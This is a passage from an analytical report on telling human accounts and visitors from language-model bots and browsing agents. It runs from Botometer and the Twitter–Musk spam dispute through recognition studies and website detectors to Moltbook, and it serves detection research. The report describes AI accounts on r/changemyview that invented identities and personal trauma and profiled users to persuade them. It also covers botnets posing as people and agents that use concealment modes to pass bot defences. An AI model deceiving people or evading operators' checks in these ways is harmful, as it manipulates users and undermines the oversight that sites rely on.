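They also checked flagged accounts by hand. In a study of tweets about vaccines, Botometer had flagged almost 198,000 accounts. Of the 121 they could inspect, 116 showed no sign of automation and five might have been bots, so the positive predictive value was about 4%. Among the party followers, they inspected 109 flagged accounts and found no bots. They concluded that the best guess for the number of social bots following the parties was zero.

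That goes further than their evidence. Finding no bots among 109 accounts is consistent with up to about 7,000 bots among the 270,572 flagged accounts, and they didn't check any accounts that Botometer had rated human. Their inspection could also have missed bots that looked like people. But their checks do show that the flagged share was a very poor estimate of the share of bots in both studies.

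### Musk, Twitter and "fewer than 5%"

Elon Musk agreed in April 2022 to buy Twitter for $44 billion. In May he put the deal on hold to investigate spam and bot accounts, and on 8 July he announced he was pulling out (Fortune, 2022). Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase. One of the main disputes was over Twitter's estimate that fewer than 5% of its monetizable daily active users (mDAU) were "false or spam accounts". Twitter's mDAU are accounts that log in on a given day through a service that can show ads or that users pay for.

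Twitter (2022) explained the estimate in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each quarter, people reviewed thousands of accounts chosen at random from mDAU. Several trained labellers independently checked each account against Twitter's rules on spam and manipulation, and any account that broke one counted as false or spam. The labellers could see private data, including contact information and how and when someone had registered the account.

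The 5% figure was not an estimate of how many accounts were automated, because people can send spam by hand and Twitter allowed useful bots, such as accounts that report earthquakes.

Musk (2022), in *Defendants' Verified Counterclaims, Answer, and Affirmative Defenses*, objected that Twitter sampled only 100 accounts a day out of more than 200 million. Twitter replied, in a court filing reproduced in *Twitter v. Musk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022), that this came to about 9,000 accounts a quarter, which was enough. Twitter was right about the sample size, because a random sample of 9,000 can measure a share of 5% to within about half a percentage point, however large the population. But sample size doesn't correct the labellers' mistakes. If they recognised only half of the spam accounts and never labelled a genuine account as spam, a measured 5% would mean a true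 share of 10%. Twitter's filing doesn't report the labellers' error rates.

For its own estimate, Musk's team ran Botometer on accounts that had publicly tweeted or liked something in the first week of July and found that a third of them might be false or spam. These accounts made up about 30% of mDAU, so even if every other account was genuine, about 10% of mDAU would be false or spam. Musk called this a conservative floor.

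The estimate was conservative about accounts that weren't visible to Botometer, but not about Botometer's false alarms. If Botometer caught 85% of false accounts and wrongly flagged 23% of genuine ones, a true share of 5% of mDAU would produce the same result. In 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil had found false alarm rates from 10.5% for accounts connected with NASA to 35.9% for staff at a German news agency. Twitter also objected that the data included accounts outside mDAU, that Musk hadn't said which threshold he used, and that Botometer had rated Musk's own account a likely bot.

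According to Musk's counterclaims, Twitter had told him that public data alone was "insufficient to perform the spam analysis". This weakened his estimate and meant that outsiders couldn't check Twitter's. Twitter said it had given Musk the labellers' decision on every account sampled in one period. Without the private data behind those decisions, he could check the arithmetic but not whether the labels were right. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before a trial could test either estimate.

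## Labelling social media accounts run by language models

Researchers who can't see a platform's private data have to judge an account by what it does in public. The criteria in older annotation studies mostly describe accounts that post from templates, which repeat themselves, make odd grammatical mistakes, ignore replies and have almost nothing in their profiles. An operator can remove all four signs by giving a language model a page of instructions.

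### Which clues still work

Campaigns that wanted many accounts to make the same claim used to post the same message from each one. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls this "CopyPasta" and uses "AIPasta" for the newer method, in which a language model rewords the message each time. The researchers based their AIPasta messages on real tweets from the #StopTheSteal and #Plandemic campaigns. A search for identical sentences quickly finds CopyPasta but misses AIPasta. Annotators can still look for reworded versions of a claim, but sincere supporters of a cause also repeat its claims in their own words.

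People now suspect good grammar more than bad grammar. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared real Reddit discussions with AI-generated ones, and many found the AI versions too polite and formal, with no slang or profanity. Even so, they failed to identify the human conversation in 39% of cases. An operator can ask the model for slang, and an annotator who distrusts correct punctuation will mislabel careful writers. Mistakes in languages other than English are also less useful for spotting bots. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a text-based Turing test in Finnish, though only 36 people completed the experiment.

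Ignored replies and thin profiles are just as easy to fix. The bots in *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024) ran on GPT-4 Turbo and posted on a private Mastodon server, a social network similar to Twitter. Before posting, each bot fetched about 30 recent posts and any notifications, and dealt with the notifications first, so such a bot probably answers more dependably than most people do. Each bot also had a 100-word description of a fictional person, which let it answer personal questions consistently.

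Timing, coordination and account history don't depend on the wording of posts, so they are more reliable signals when a language model writes the text. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*, identified state-sponsored trolls from the sequence of their actions and the feedback they received, without using any text. Rewriting the posts with a language model wouldn't directly affect this method. But a troll may be a person, so the method finds accounts that work for a campaign without showing whether software runs them.

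Operators can also disguise timing by adding random delays to replies and scheduling a nightly break in posting. Posting history is harder to fake, because an account created last month can't have posts from 2015. An operator can buy an old account, as the VKontakte traders' customers could, but an abrupt change of subject or style may then reveal the sale. Annotators need the account's full archive to see such a change.

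### What people recognised when researchers ran the bots

In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) put people and language-model bots on the same Mastodon server. The team wrote ten personas and gave each to GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2, making 30 bots. Students discussed political news with the bots in three four-day rounds. The students knew that there were bots but not how many. After each round, they ticked the accounts they believed were bots on a list of half of each model's accounts and half of the human accounts. The team collected 36 completed surveys from 26 people.

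The students classified 42% of the accounts correctly. Roughly 70% of the accounts on the list were bots, so a student who ticked every account as a bot would have scored about 70%, but most ticked only a few. The published figures imply that the students recognised about 23% of the bots and 90% of the humans, much like the crowd that judged social spambots in 2017.

The task was unusual because the students also had to play assigned personas, using the same descriptions the bots received, so the human accounts weren't behaving naturally. Accounts also had names like "User1" and no photos or biographies. But the bots had no memory of earlier conversations, which should have made them easier to catch. Recognition varied little with the model but a lot with the persona. Students recognised an upbeat influencer far more readily than a joking freelance journalist or a young woman posting about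 the environment. A recognition rate therefore depends heavily on how the operator writes the instructions.

For a follow-up, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed replies from the recorded discussions to 1,095 people who hadn't taken part. Each person saw two threads of five replies each and marked those they thought came from bots. They were also right 42% of the time, though the match means little because accuracy depends on the mix of bots and humans. Fifty-four people got all five replies right in one of their two threads, compared with about 65 expected if everyone had tossed a coin for each reply.

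These models are now several generations old. Jones and Bergen tested newer ones in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses their transcripts, describes a study in which 284 participants each completed eight rounds. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then chose which was human. Some versions of the models were told to play an introverted, nerdy student who was into internet culture.

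Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human in 73% of games, according to *Who are you?* (2026), and the real human in only 27%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so they noticed a difference between the model and the human but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Taking a majority vote among interrogators would make wrong labels more common.

People also often fail Turing tests. In earlier work by Jones and Bergen, interrogators judged human participants to be human only 66% of the time. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a person or a bot. Players correctly guessed which it was 68% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when their partner was a bot.

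In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied conditions closer to ordinary social media use than a chat in which someone is trying to spot the machine. They had 786 people work on tasks in text chats, in groups of three that could include one or two undisclosed AI agents. Afterwards, each participant labelled both teammates "human", "AI" or "not sure". Participants labelled 31.7% of the AI agents and 27.6% of the humans as AI. These rates are so close that a count of agents based on such labels would be almost useless, even after correcting for labelling errors.

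Yan and colleagues' classifier could tell very accurately from the chats which teammates were automated. The participants had relied on impressions of speed, fluency and how scripted a teammate sounded, which were only weakly related to whether that teammate was automated. Annotators might therefore do better with measurements, such as reply times across a whole conversation, than with a transcript alone. The classifier had an advantage, though, because all the agents came from the same team, and another operator's agents might converse differently.

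*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports more encouraging results from 17 human participants, who could often identify AI agents after group discussions. The agents wrote much longer messages than people did, but a limit on message length would remove that clue.

The security company Surfshark, which sells privacy products, ran a larger simulation in which 1,722 participants recognised about 40% of AI bots (김, 2026, *SNS AI 봇, 친근할수록 더 못 알아본다*). They recognised 38% of bots with a friendly, reasonable tone and 50.2% of hostile ones. The difference is plausible, since people may expect a bot to be aggressive. But the 40% means little without knowing how often participants mistook humans for bots.

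### Do practised readers do better?

General familiarity with AI seems to help very little. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and how often people used chatbots or how much they said they knew about language models. In Radivojevic and colleagues' first experiment, students of science and engineering, most of them in computing, were right 41% of the time, compared with 46% for students of other subjects.

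Yan and colleagues found no reliable link with AI literacy either, and concluded that participants were uniformly poor at the task. That conclusion is too strong, because each person judged only two teammates, which makes it hard to tell a skilled judge from a lucky one. Such noisy scores would also hide a modest benefit from AI literacy.

Russell and colleagues carefully selected the five readers who did so well on AI-written articles, which may explain why their results seem to contradict all this. In a pilot, the only reader with high accuracy was someone who edited AI text every day. The team wanted to find the upper limit of human ability, so it then looked for people with similar backgrounds in editing or writing and used those who passed a performance test.

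Researchers should choose annotators by their scores on test accounts, not by how often they use ChatGPT. The test should use the same kind of material as the study, since skill at spotting AI-written articles may not carry over to short replies.

Replacing human annotators with language models may not produce better labels. In the Turing Hotel experiment, AI judges consistently did worse than human ones. When La Gatta and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B label accounts in TwiBot-20, it found 23% of the bots with no examples and 33% with four. Its overall accuracy was 56% to 57%, about what it would have scored by calling every account a bot. Newer models may well do better, but they need the same test on accounts with known labels.

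### The r/changemyview experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview without telling the other users. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the archive that the forum's moderators later released, which contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

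For each post, the system generated sixteen possible replies, and a language model compared them in a tournament. The system posted the winner after a random delay. It used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. One version of GPT-4o had extra training on comments that had changed people's minds. Some replies were personalised using another model's guesses about the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their posting history.

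The accounts also invented personal details. They claimed an identity, such as a profession or a background, in 43% of the comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. Some described personal trauma. Users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account.

The researchers, not users, revealed the experiment. They told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Some readers may have been suspicious and said nothing, but nobody asked them during the experiment whether they thought the accounts were human, so there is no recognition rate to compare with the laboratory studies.

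The archive suggests which clues an annotator could have used. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts rarely returned to a thread to continue an argument, which is unusual in a forum devoted to arguing. They also rarely backed one another up, so looking for mutual support would have revealed little. As a group, they cited outside sources more and were more adversarial than human commenters. A reader could not have noticed this pattern from a single comment of about 226 words. Someone who read all of an account's comments, about 46 on average, could also have checked whether its life stories were compatible.

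Users and moderators objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling of people without their consent. The agents also had instructions not to prioritise ethical considerations when persuading people. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The accounts are now banned, and the study's principal investigator received a formal warning.

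The surest way for researchers to get correct labels is to run the agents themselves. A live forum is the most realistic place to do this, but the people there haven't agreed to take part. A closed server with recruited participants avoids this ethical problem but is somewhat less realistic, because participants who know that bots are present will look for them.

### Accounts that gave themselves away

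Researchers can also find these accounts when operators make mistakes. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes fox8, a botnet of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. Some had posted refusals in which ChatGPT identified itself as an AI language model, evidently because the operator published whatever the model returned. Yang and Menczer used such messages to find the accounts and then checked them by hand.

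The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* describes a botnet whose accounts used stolen pictures, replied to and retweeted one another, and promoted suspicious websites about cryptocurrency and news. Their coordination made them detectable as a group, but the best available detectors of AI-written text could not distinguish them from human accounts.

A refusal message is strong evidence that a language model writes an account's posts, though a person may occasionally post one as a joke. But searching for refusals mostly finds accounts with careless operators, so the accounts found this way aren't typical. Suppose a model refuses one request in 500. If the operator publishes everything, an account with 1,000 posts has an 86% chance of including at least one refusal. If the operator automatically deletes any post containing the words "language model",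 the account will rarely appear in the search results.

A detector tested on accounts found through their operators' mistakes can look much better than it is. Suppose a fifth of AI-run accounts have careless operators, and a detector finds 95% of those accounts but only 30% of the rest. Its measured sensitivity would be 95%, although it would find only 43% of all AI-run accounts.

The missing operators may also be the most important. Researchers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany argue that a sophisticated disguise costs more, which suggests an actor with more resources, and that the effort put into hiding a campaign indicates how much its organisers would lose if exposed. If they are right, a dataset built from slips will contain plenty of cryptocurrency spam and few well-funded political campaigns.

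The coordination that made fox8 detectable may also be typical of careless operators. The Zurich accounts, whose operators were more careful, showed few signs of supporting one another.

### AI-written text and automated accounts

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show which accounts are automated. Who wrote a post and who runs the account are separate questions:

| | A person runs the account | Software runs the account |
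|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the text | an ordinary user | an agent that reposts news or other people's jokes |
| A model wrote the text | someone who pastes in replies from ChatGPT | an agent that writes its own posts |

*TRACE-Bot* (2026), a detector for accounts run by language models, assumes that such accounts post AI-written tweets. It applies two text detectors to everything an account has posted, summarises the scores, for example by their average and the share above a threshold, and combines these summaries with other information about the account. The text scores help find agents that write their own posts, but they will also be high for a person who has a model polish every tweet because English is their second language, and low for an agent that reposts human text.

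Another reason to ask annotators about the text and the account separately is that people increasingly use language models for their own writing. If half the people in a discussion let a model tidy up their posts, most of the AI-written text there could come from accounts that nobody would call bots.

### From single messages to campaigns

Text detectors are unreliable on individual short posts, which contain very little text. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, combines the detection results for many messages and looks for concentrations in particular periods, topics and groups of users. To test the method, Grimme inserted GPT-generated messages into real streams of posts. RoBERTa, a language model often used to classify text, was the best of the message detectors. Combining the results made the artificial campaigns clearly detectable.

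Combining a detector's results across many messages can reveal a campaign. Suppose a detector catches 70% of AI-written messages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. In an hour with 1,000 messages on a topic, all written by people, it will flag about 50, and chance will rarely move that number by more than 14. If 80 of the 1,000 are instead AI-written, it will flag about 102. That increase is much larger than chance would usually produce, but about 46 of the 102 flagged messages came from people, so a flag doesn't reliably show who belongs to the campaign.

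The calculation assumes that false alarms are spread evenly, but they may not be. If a charity asks its supporters to post a formally worded appeal, a detector that mistakes formal writing for AI will flag hundreds of supporters within an hour. Combining the verdicts then makes the false result look more convincing.

Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. Grimme knew the correct labels for the artificial campaigns, having inserted the messages, but the detector's verdicts on the election posts do not confirm that a model wrote them, still less that software ran the accounts. More agents could explain the increase, but so could more people using ChatGPT to write their posts, or a shift to topics on which the detector makes more mistakes.

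Researchers could easily check the method by running it on posts about the 2020 election. ChatGPT didn't exist then, so nearly every flagged message would be a false alarm, and any "campaigns" the method found would show how often ordinary political activity looks artificial. This would help establish whether the text was AI-written, but researchers would still need records from the platform or the accounts' operators to find out whether the accounts were automated.

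## Telling browsing agents from human visitors on websites

Someone reading a social media profile sees the text, the pictures and the times of the posts. A website's operator can also see how a visitor's computer connected, what browser it uses, and how the visitor typed, scrolled and clicked. A browsing agent may write a product review that sounds entirely human but enter it into the form in a way that no person would.

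### What a website records

A website's first evidence about a visitor is network data. Each request carries an internet address, which often shows whether the connection comes from a home or a data centre. Before an encrypted page loads, the visitor's software also sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and that list varies by program.

Once the page loads, a script on it can read the browser's characteristics, such as screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Researchers call the combination a browser fingerprint. It is often distinctive enough for the site to recognise the same computer on a later visit.

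The script can also record key presses, scrolling, pointer movements and clicks. Researchers who run online surveys log the same signals. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) also recommends tracking how often participants switch windows, which can reveal a person who keeps leaving the survey to consult a chatbot.

Commercial detectors combine several kinds of evidence. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, scores each visitor from 0 to 1, and a low score means the visitor is probably automated. According to *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), the score draws on behaviour and the visitor's history with suspicious sites, but the method is not fully public.

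### A private address for every visitor

On an ordinary website, researchers have the same problem as on Twitter, because nobody can tell them which visits were automated. They can avoid this by building a honey site, a website that exists only to record visitors whose identity the researchers already know.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) made a separate copy of their site for each agent and each volunteer, at an address containing ten random characters. The server returned an error for any address the team hadn't issued, which kept out stray crawlers. Every recorded visit therefore had a known source, so the team could label it without guessing.

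The agent labels are more reliable than the human labels because the team started every agent itself. The volunteers were students who worked on their own computers for extra credit, and labeling them all "human" assumes that none of them handed the task to an agent.

### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues had seven AI agents and 56 students book a flight, shop, and write a reply on a forum. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. The team ran 1,000 trials with each agent, and the students contributed 546 trials in total. From each trial, the team calculated 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones.

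The team trained a classifier on 80% of the trials and tested whether it could identify the visitor in each of the rest as one of the seven agents or as a human. They measured its performance with F1, which combines the share of each group that the classifier finds with the share of its labels that are right, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Evidence | F1, agents only | F1, agents and humans |
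|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Behaviour | 0.9993 | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Browser data could not distinguish agents that shared a browser and a computer. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical fingerprints on the team's Mac, and the classifier labeled all three as Atlas. The students' fingerprints differed from the agents' because the students used other computers. Claude for Chrome runs in the customer's own browser, so in everyday use the customer and the agent may well have the same fingerprint.

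Behaviour separated the groups much better. The students' pointers moved continuously across the page, while the agents' pointers appeared at the target when they clicked. Some agents pasted text or filled in a field without pressing any keys, and others typed far faster and more evenly than the students. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Correcting mistakes was a poor sign of a human, since Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as the students did.

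The classifier took about a minute to reach its best score with both kinds of evidence, and about three minutes with behaviour alone. Most agents finished a task within three minutes, so a site that relied on behaviour alone would often identify an agent only at the end of its visit.

A perfect score on so few people also does not rule out false alarms. The detector made no errors on about 109 human trials in the test set, which is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 3%. On a site that agents seldom visit, a 3% rate could produce more false alarms than correct flags, as with rare bots on Twitter. The rate could be even higher for people whose trials were not in the training set, because a random split can put one student's trials in both the training and test sets.

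### One detector finds seven agents and another finds one

Wang and colleagues then switched on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots and had the seven agents repeat the tasks. Six finished. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is in its directory of verified bots, so it probably recognised Manus by its declared identity rather than its behaviour. It also blocked some requests from servers belonging to the makers of three other agents, but those agents still completed their tasks.

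The team ran the agents itself and so knew they were automated, which makes Cloudflare's six misses certain. Without known labels, this would have been another disagreement between two detectors, and a researcher could not have told whether Cloudflare had missed six agents or *FP-Agent* had raised six false alarms.

The comparison still favors the team's classifier, which was trained on thousands of visits by the same seven agents to the same site, while Cloudflare's free controls are aimed largely at crawlers. It also measured only how many agents each tool caught. A company that protects millions of sites may let more agents through so that it turns away fewer customers.

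### Agents that pass every defence

Fayolle and colleagues tested a wider range of defences. They set up nine honeypot servers, each with a different defence or combination of defences, and sent twelve tools to them in January and February 2026. Three were simple download programs, three were conventional tools for automating a browser, and six were agents built on language models. The team ran the agents in 16 set-ups, which differed in the model, the place where the browser ran, and whether a concealment mode was on. The published results give these totals:

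| Defence | Agent set-ups let through, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| File asking bots to stay out | 16 |
| Filter on the program's stated name | 16 |
| Calculation that the browser must complete | 16 |
| Turnstile, Cloudflare's background check | 14 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | 13 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 10 |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA puzzle | 4 |
| Both Cloudflare defences, with the file and the name filter | 10 |
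| Puzzle and calculation, with the file and the name filter | 4 |

OpenClaw passed every defence with both models tested, and Claude for Chrome did so with one of two. In those cases, a website owner who had installed all these defences would have seen every one of them let the agent in. The combination in the last row stopped no more agents than the puzzle did alone, because its other three parts let every agent through.

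Fayolle and colleagues then trained their own classifier on the visits, without using any behaviour. It identified the tool, or the human, with these accuracies:

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encryption data | 45% |
| Internet address and its owner | 60% |
| Both kinds of network data | 81% |
| Browser characteristics | 93% |
| Everything | 99.3% |

The servers therefore received data that could be used to recognise the agents, even when the defences let them in. Cloud agents were the easiest to identify from network data because each usually ran in the same few environments. Agents on the team's laptops were harder to identify because they shared a network and often the same encryption software.

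The team made the human visits themselves, using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux laptops. The agents that ran locally used the same laptops, so the classifier couldn't separate them from people just by recognising the computer. In that respect the test is fairer than the one in *FP-Agent*. But data from two laptops provides almost no evidence of how the classifier would label a visitor with an old phone, an unusual browser or strict privacy settings.

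### Human to a reader, automated to an instrument

Software that tracks pointer movements may detect an agent even if its writing convinces a human reader, because training on human writing doesn't teach a language model to move a pointer as a person does. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) describes a similar gap in agents that operate phones, which vary in their decisions but often carry them out mechanically.

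In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) found that their detector told agents from human visitors by the way an agent's automation software produces clicks and pointer movements. It worked just as well without the features they had designed to capture pauses while the model reasoned and the bursts of action they expected to follow. The detector would probably also flag a simple script that used the same software, so it can label a visit automated but can't show that a language model made the decisions.

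*FP-Agent* provides further evidence that developers do not build every agent to pass as human. Wang and colleagues concluded that the agents they tested do not actively evade detection with their default settings. Although the agents' text might fool a reader, their developers had evidently not tried very hard to get past detection software.

Other developers do try to hide that their agents are automated, with mixed results. Fayolle and colleagues found that concealment modes often made agents easier to detect. Crawl4AI and the cloud version of Browser Use both passed reCAPTCHA v3 normally but failed it with concealment on. Concealment often gave the browser contradictory characteristics, which were themselves a sign of automation.

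Human visitors can also look automated to a detector. A password manager fills in a field without key presses, and someone who navigates by keyboard may hardly move the pointer. Such visitors are probably rare among undergraduates doing a short exercise, but a bank or a public service has to serve them.

### A perfect score and a skipped page

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 visits by each of six agents, one visit by each of 30 people, and 90 visits by conventional crawlers. Their site had some deliberately odd pages. One had a button that appeared only when the pointer rested on a panel, and another had a quiz whose answer buttons had misleading labels in the page's code.

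The classifier correctly identified every agent and every person from their behaviour. It was 86% accurate with the timing of requests alone, 82% with request headers and 77% with encryption data. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had almost identical network data, and the classifier never correctly identified Gemini from headers or encryption data.

Each person made only one visit, so the classifier was tested only on people it hadn't seen before, which the random split in *FP-Agent* doesn't guarantee. However, all 30 people used a laptop belonging to the team. When Kang and colleagues removed features that might identify the computer or network, the F1 score for recognising humans from encryption data fell from 0.97 to 0.84, while the score from behavioural data stayed perfect.

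That perfect score may depend on which pages visitors opened, which was among the behavioural features. Four of the six agents skipped the last page on all 30 visits, while the people had instructions to complete every page. Whether a visitor opened the last page could therefore be enough to separate those four agents from the people, much as the word "earthquake" separated humans from bots in the Twitter dataset that Hays and colleagues examined. The agents also differed from people in other ways, so the classifier may not have needed this feature, but the score alone is not enough to tell which differences it used.

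### Identifying the model behind the agent

The same kind of evidence can sometimes reveal which language model an agent uses. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same harness, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its commands. The agents answered questions using Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon while a script recorded their actions. The team considers identification a security risk because a malicious site that recognized the model could choose an attack known to work on it.

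The team's main classifier reached an F1 of 97% for one model on one set of tasks. Its average over all 14 models was 73% to 79%, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. Timing was the most useful evidence. The average F1 rose from 27% after ten actions to 72% after a hundred. The experiment included no people, because the team assumed that the site had already identified the visitor as an agent.

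In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked agents questions instead of watching their behaviour. Models have stable preferences even when no answer is correct. When asked 20 times to pick a colour of the rainbow, two models always chose red and two others always chose blue. Answers to ten multiple-choice questions identified which of 25 models was answering with 99.0% accuracy. The method also worked across four different agents, because a model's answers don't depend on how the agent clicks. But it identifies the source of the answers, so a person who copied them from a chatbot could be mistaken for an agent.

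### Agents, tasks and sites that the classifier has not seen

A classifier that recognises visits from its own experiment may fail on others, as many Twitter detectors did. Two of the studies measured this directly, by holding back a task, a site or a harness during training:

| New to the classifier | Study | F1 on familiar visits | F1 on new visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, behaviour only | Wang and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.63–0.80 |
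| Task, behaviour and browser | Wang and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Task on the same site | Lugoloobi and colleagues | 0.73–0.79 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Site | Lugoloobi and colleagues | 0.71–0.81 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Harness (six models) | Lugoloobi and colleagues | 0.80–0.83 | 0.10–0.21 |

With a new harness, the classifier scored close to the 0.17 expected from guessing. Its scores recovered when the team trained it on both harnesses, and training on both sets of tasks from a site had a similar effect. A site owner who keeps collecting labelled visits can therefore identify models fairly well, but a classifier trained elsewhere may be useless.

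Browser data seem to improve the classifier's performance in *FP-Agent*, but perhaps because it recognised some computers from earlier tasks. The same students did all three tasks on their own computers, and the team ran its local agents on the same few machines throughout. However, F1 also falls when a classifier confuses one agent with another, so a score of 0.63 doesn't mean that a third of the agents passed as human.

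Recognising that an agent is new is even harder. Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time and tested whether the classifier could distinguish its visits from those of known models. Most AUCs were above 0.60, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When Seed-2.0-Lite was left out, its AUC was below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, although it was the easiest model to identify after training.

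A site owner may only want to know whether a visitor is automated. To test whether detectors can determine this for agents missing from their training data, Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors on visits by people and simulated bots, then ran them on 1,025 visits by Claude. Three of the detectors labelled 39%, 35% and 30% of Claude's visits human, while the fourth labelled all of them automated.

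When the team added agents to the training data as a third category, the detectors stopped missing them. Three of the detectors had failed earlier, and the simplest explanation is that they had no examples of agents to learn from, as will be true for every site owner when a new kind of agent appears. Choudhary and colleagues instead blame the division into humans and bots, but the fourth detector used the same two labels and missed no agents. They also acknowledge that training a detector with agents labelled as bots would have solved the problem.

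The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The human visits came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while Claude filled in forms, scrolled and logged in. After the team removed the evidence that depended on typing and scrolling, its three-category detectors still caught every agent. But different systems recorded the people and the agents, so the detectors could have learned some differences between the recordings.

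The largest gap in the studies by Wang, Fayolle, Kang and their colleagues is that none tested an unchanged classifier on a later release of an agent. Each team trained and tested its classifiers on visits from the same data collection. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed while Wang and colleagues were collecting data, and Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably within four months. A simple test would be to save a classifier and run the same tasks again with the next release.

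The experiments also leave out visits that a person and an agent share. For example, a customer might choose a flight and then let the agent in the same browser fill in the passenger details. Either a person or an agent carried out each trial in *FP-Agent* alone, so its scores don't show whether a classifier could detect when the handover happened. For shared visits, labeling each action would be more useful than labeling the whole session.

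Social networks could also record pointer movements and key presses when an agent posts through their websites. Outside researchers have no access to these records, and there are none for an agent that posts through a programming interface.

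## Moltbook: finding the humans on a site meant for agents

Moltbook, a forum laid out like Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026 for AI agents only. People could read it, but in theory they could take part only through agents they had set up. Researchers therefore tried to work out which posts a person had written or prompted, whereas bot detection usually means looking for automated accounts among human ones.

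Within days, accounts on Moltbook had debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". We can learn much less about AI from posts like these if people told the agents to write them.

### How people got in

Joining Moltbook did not require proof that an AI would do the posting. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent registered with a single request to the site, and its owner then confirmed the account by email and with a post on X.

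Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, summarises outside investigations of the site. The security firm Wiz discovered that Moltbook had left its database unsecured, and learned from the data that about 17,000 human accounts owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never been on the site.

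The ownership figure is weak evidence of human posting. Someone with 88 agents can't easily write for all of them, so a high ratio is, if anything, a sign of automation. Most of the registered agents also never posted. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, found posts or comments from only 181,585 agents up to mid-June. The flaw is a bigger problem for labelling, because a post under an agent's name could have come from the agent, its owner or a stranger. Li gives no figure for how often anyone exploited the flaw.

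### Li's timing method

Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent on a schedule called its heartbeat. Each time it wakes, the agent reads the site, decides whether to post, and then waits for the next scheduled time. According to Li, Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post right away would make those intervals irregular.

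Li calculated the gaps between each account's posts, leaving out comments because an agent may reply to others at any time. Li dropped gaps of less than a second as duplicates, then divided the standard deviation of the remaining gaps by their mean. The result is 0 if the gaps are all equal, about 1 if the posts come at random times, and above 1 if bursts of posts are separated by long silences.

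Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts in the data had the five posts that Li required:

| Score | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The human-influenced accounts are a majority of those Li could score, but fewer than 10% of all the accounts in the data.

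A "human-influenced" account can also be automated. Li found 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma", all from accounts with very irregular timing. A person probably chose the message, but a script probably posted it. Four other accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li collected in the first ten days, often within seconds of one another. Li attributes them to a human controller using a script, and such accounts are bots by this report's definition.

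### Two cross-checks that found no association

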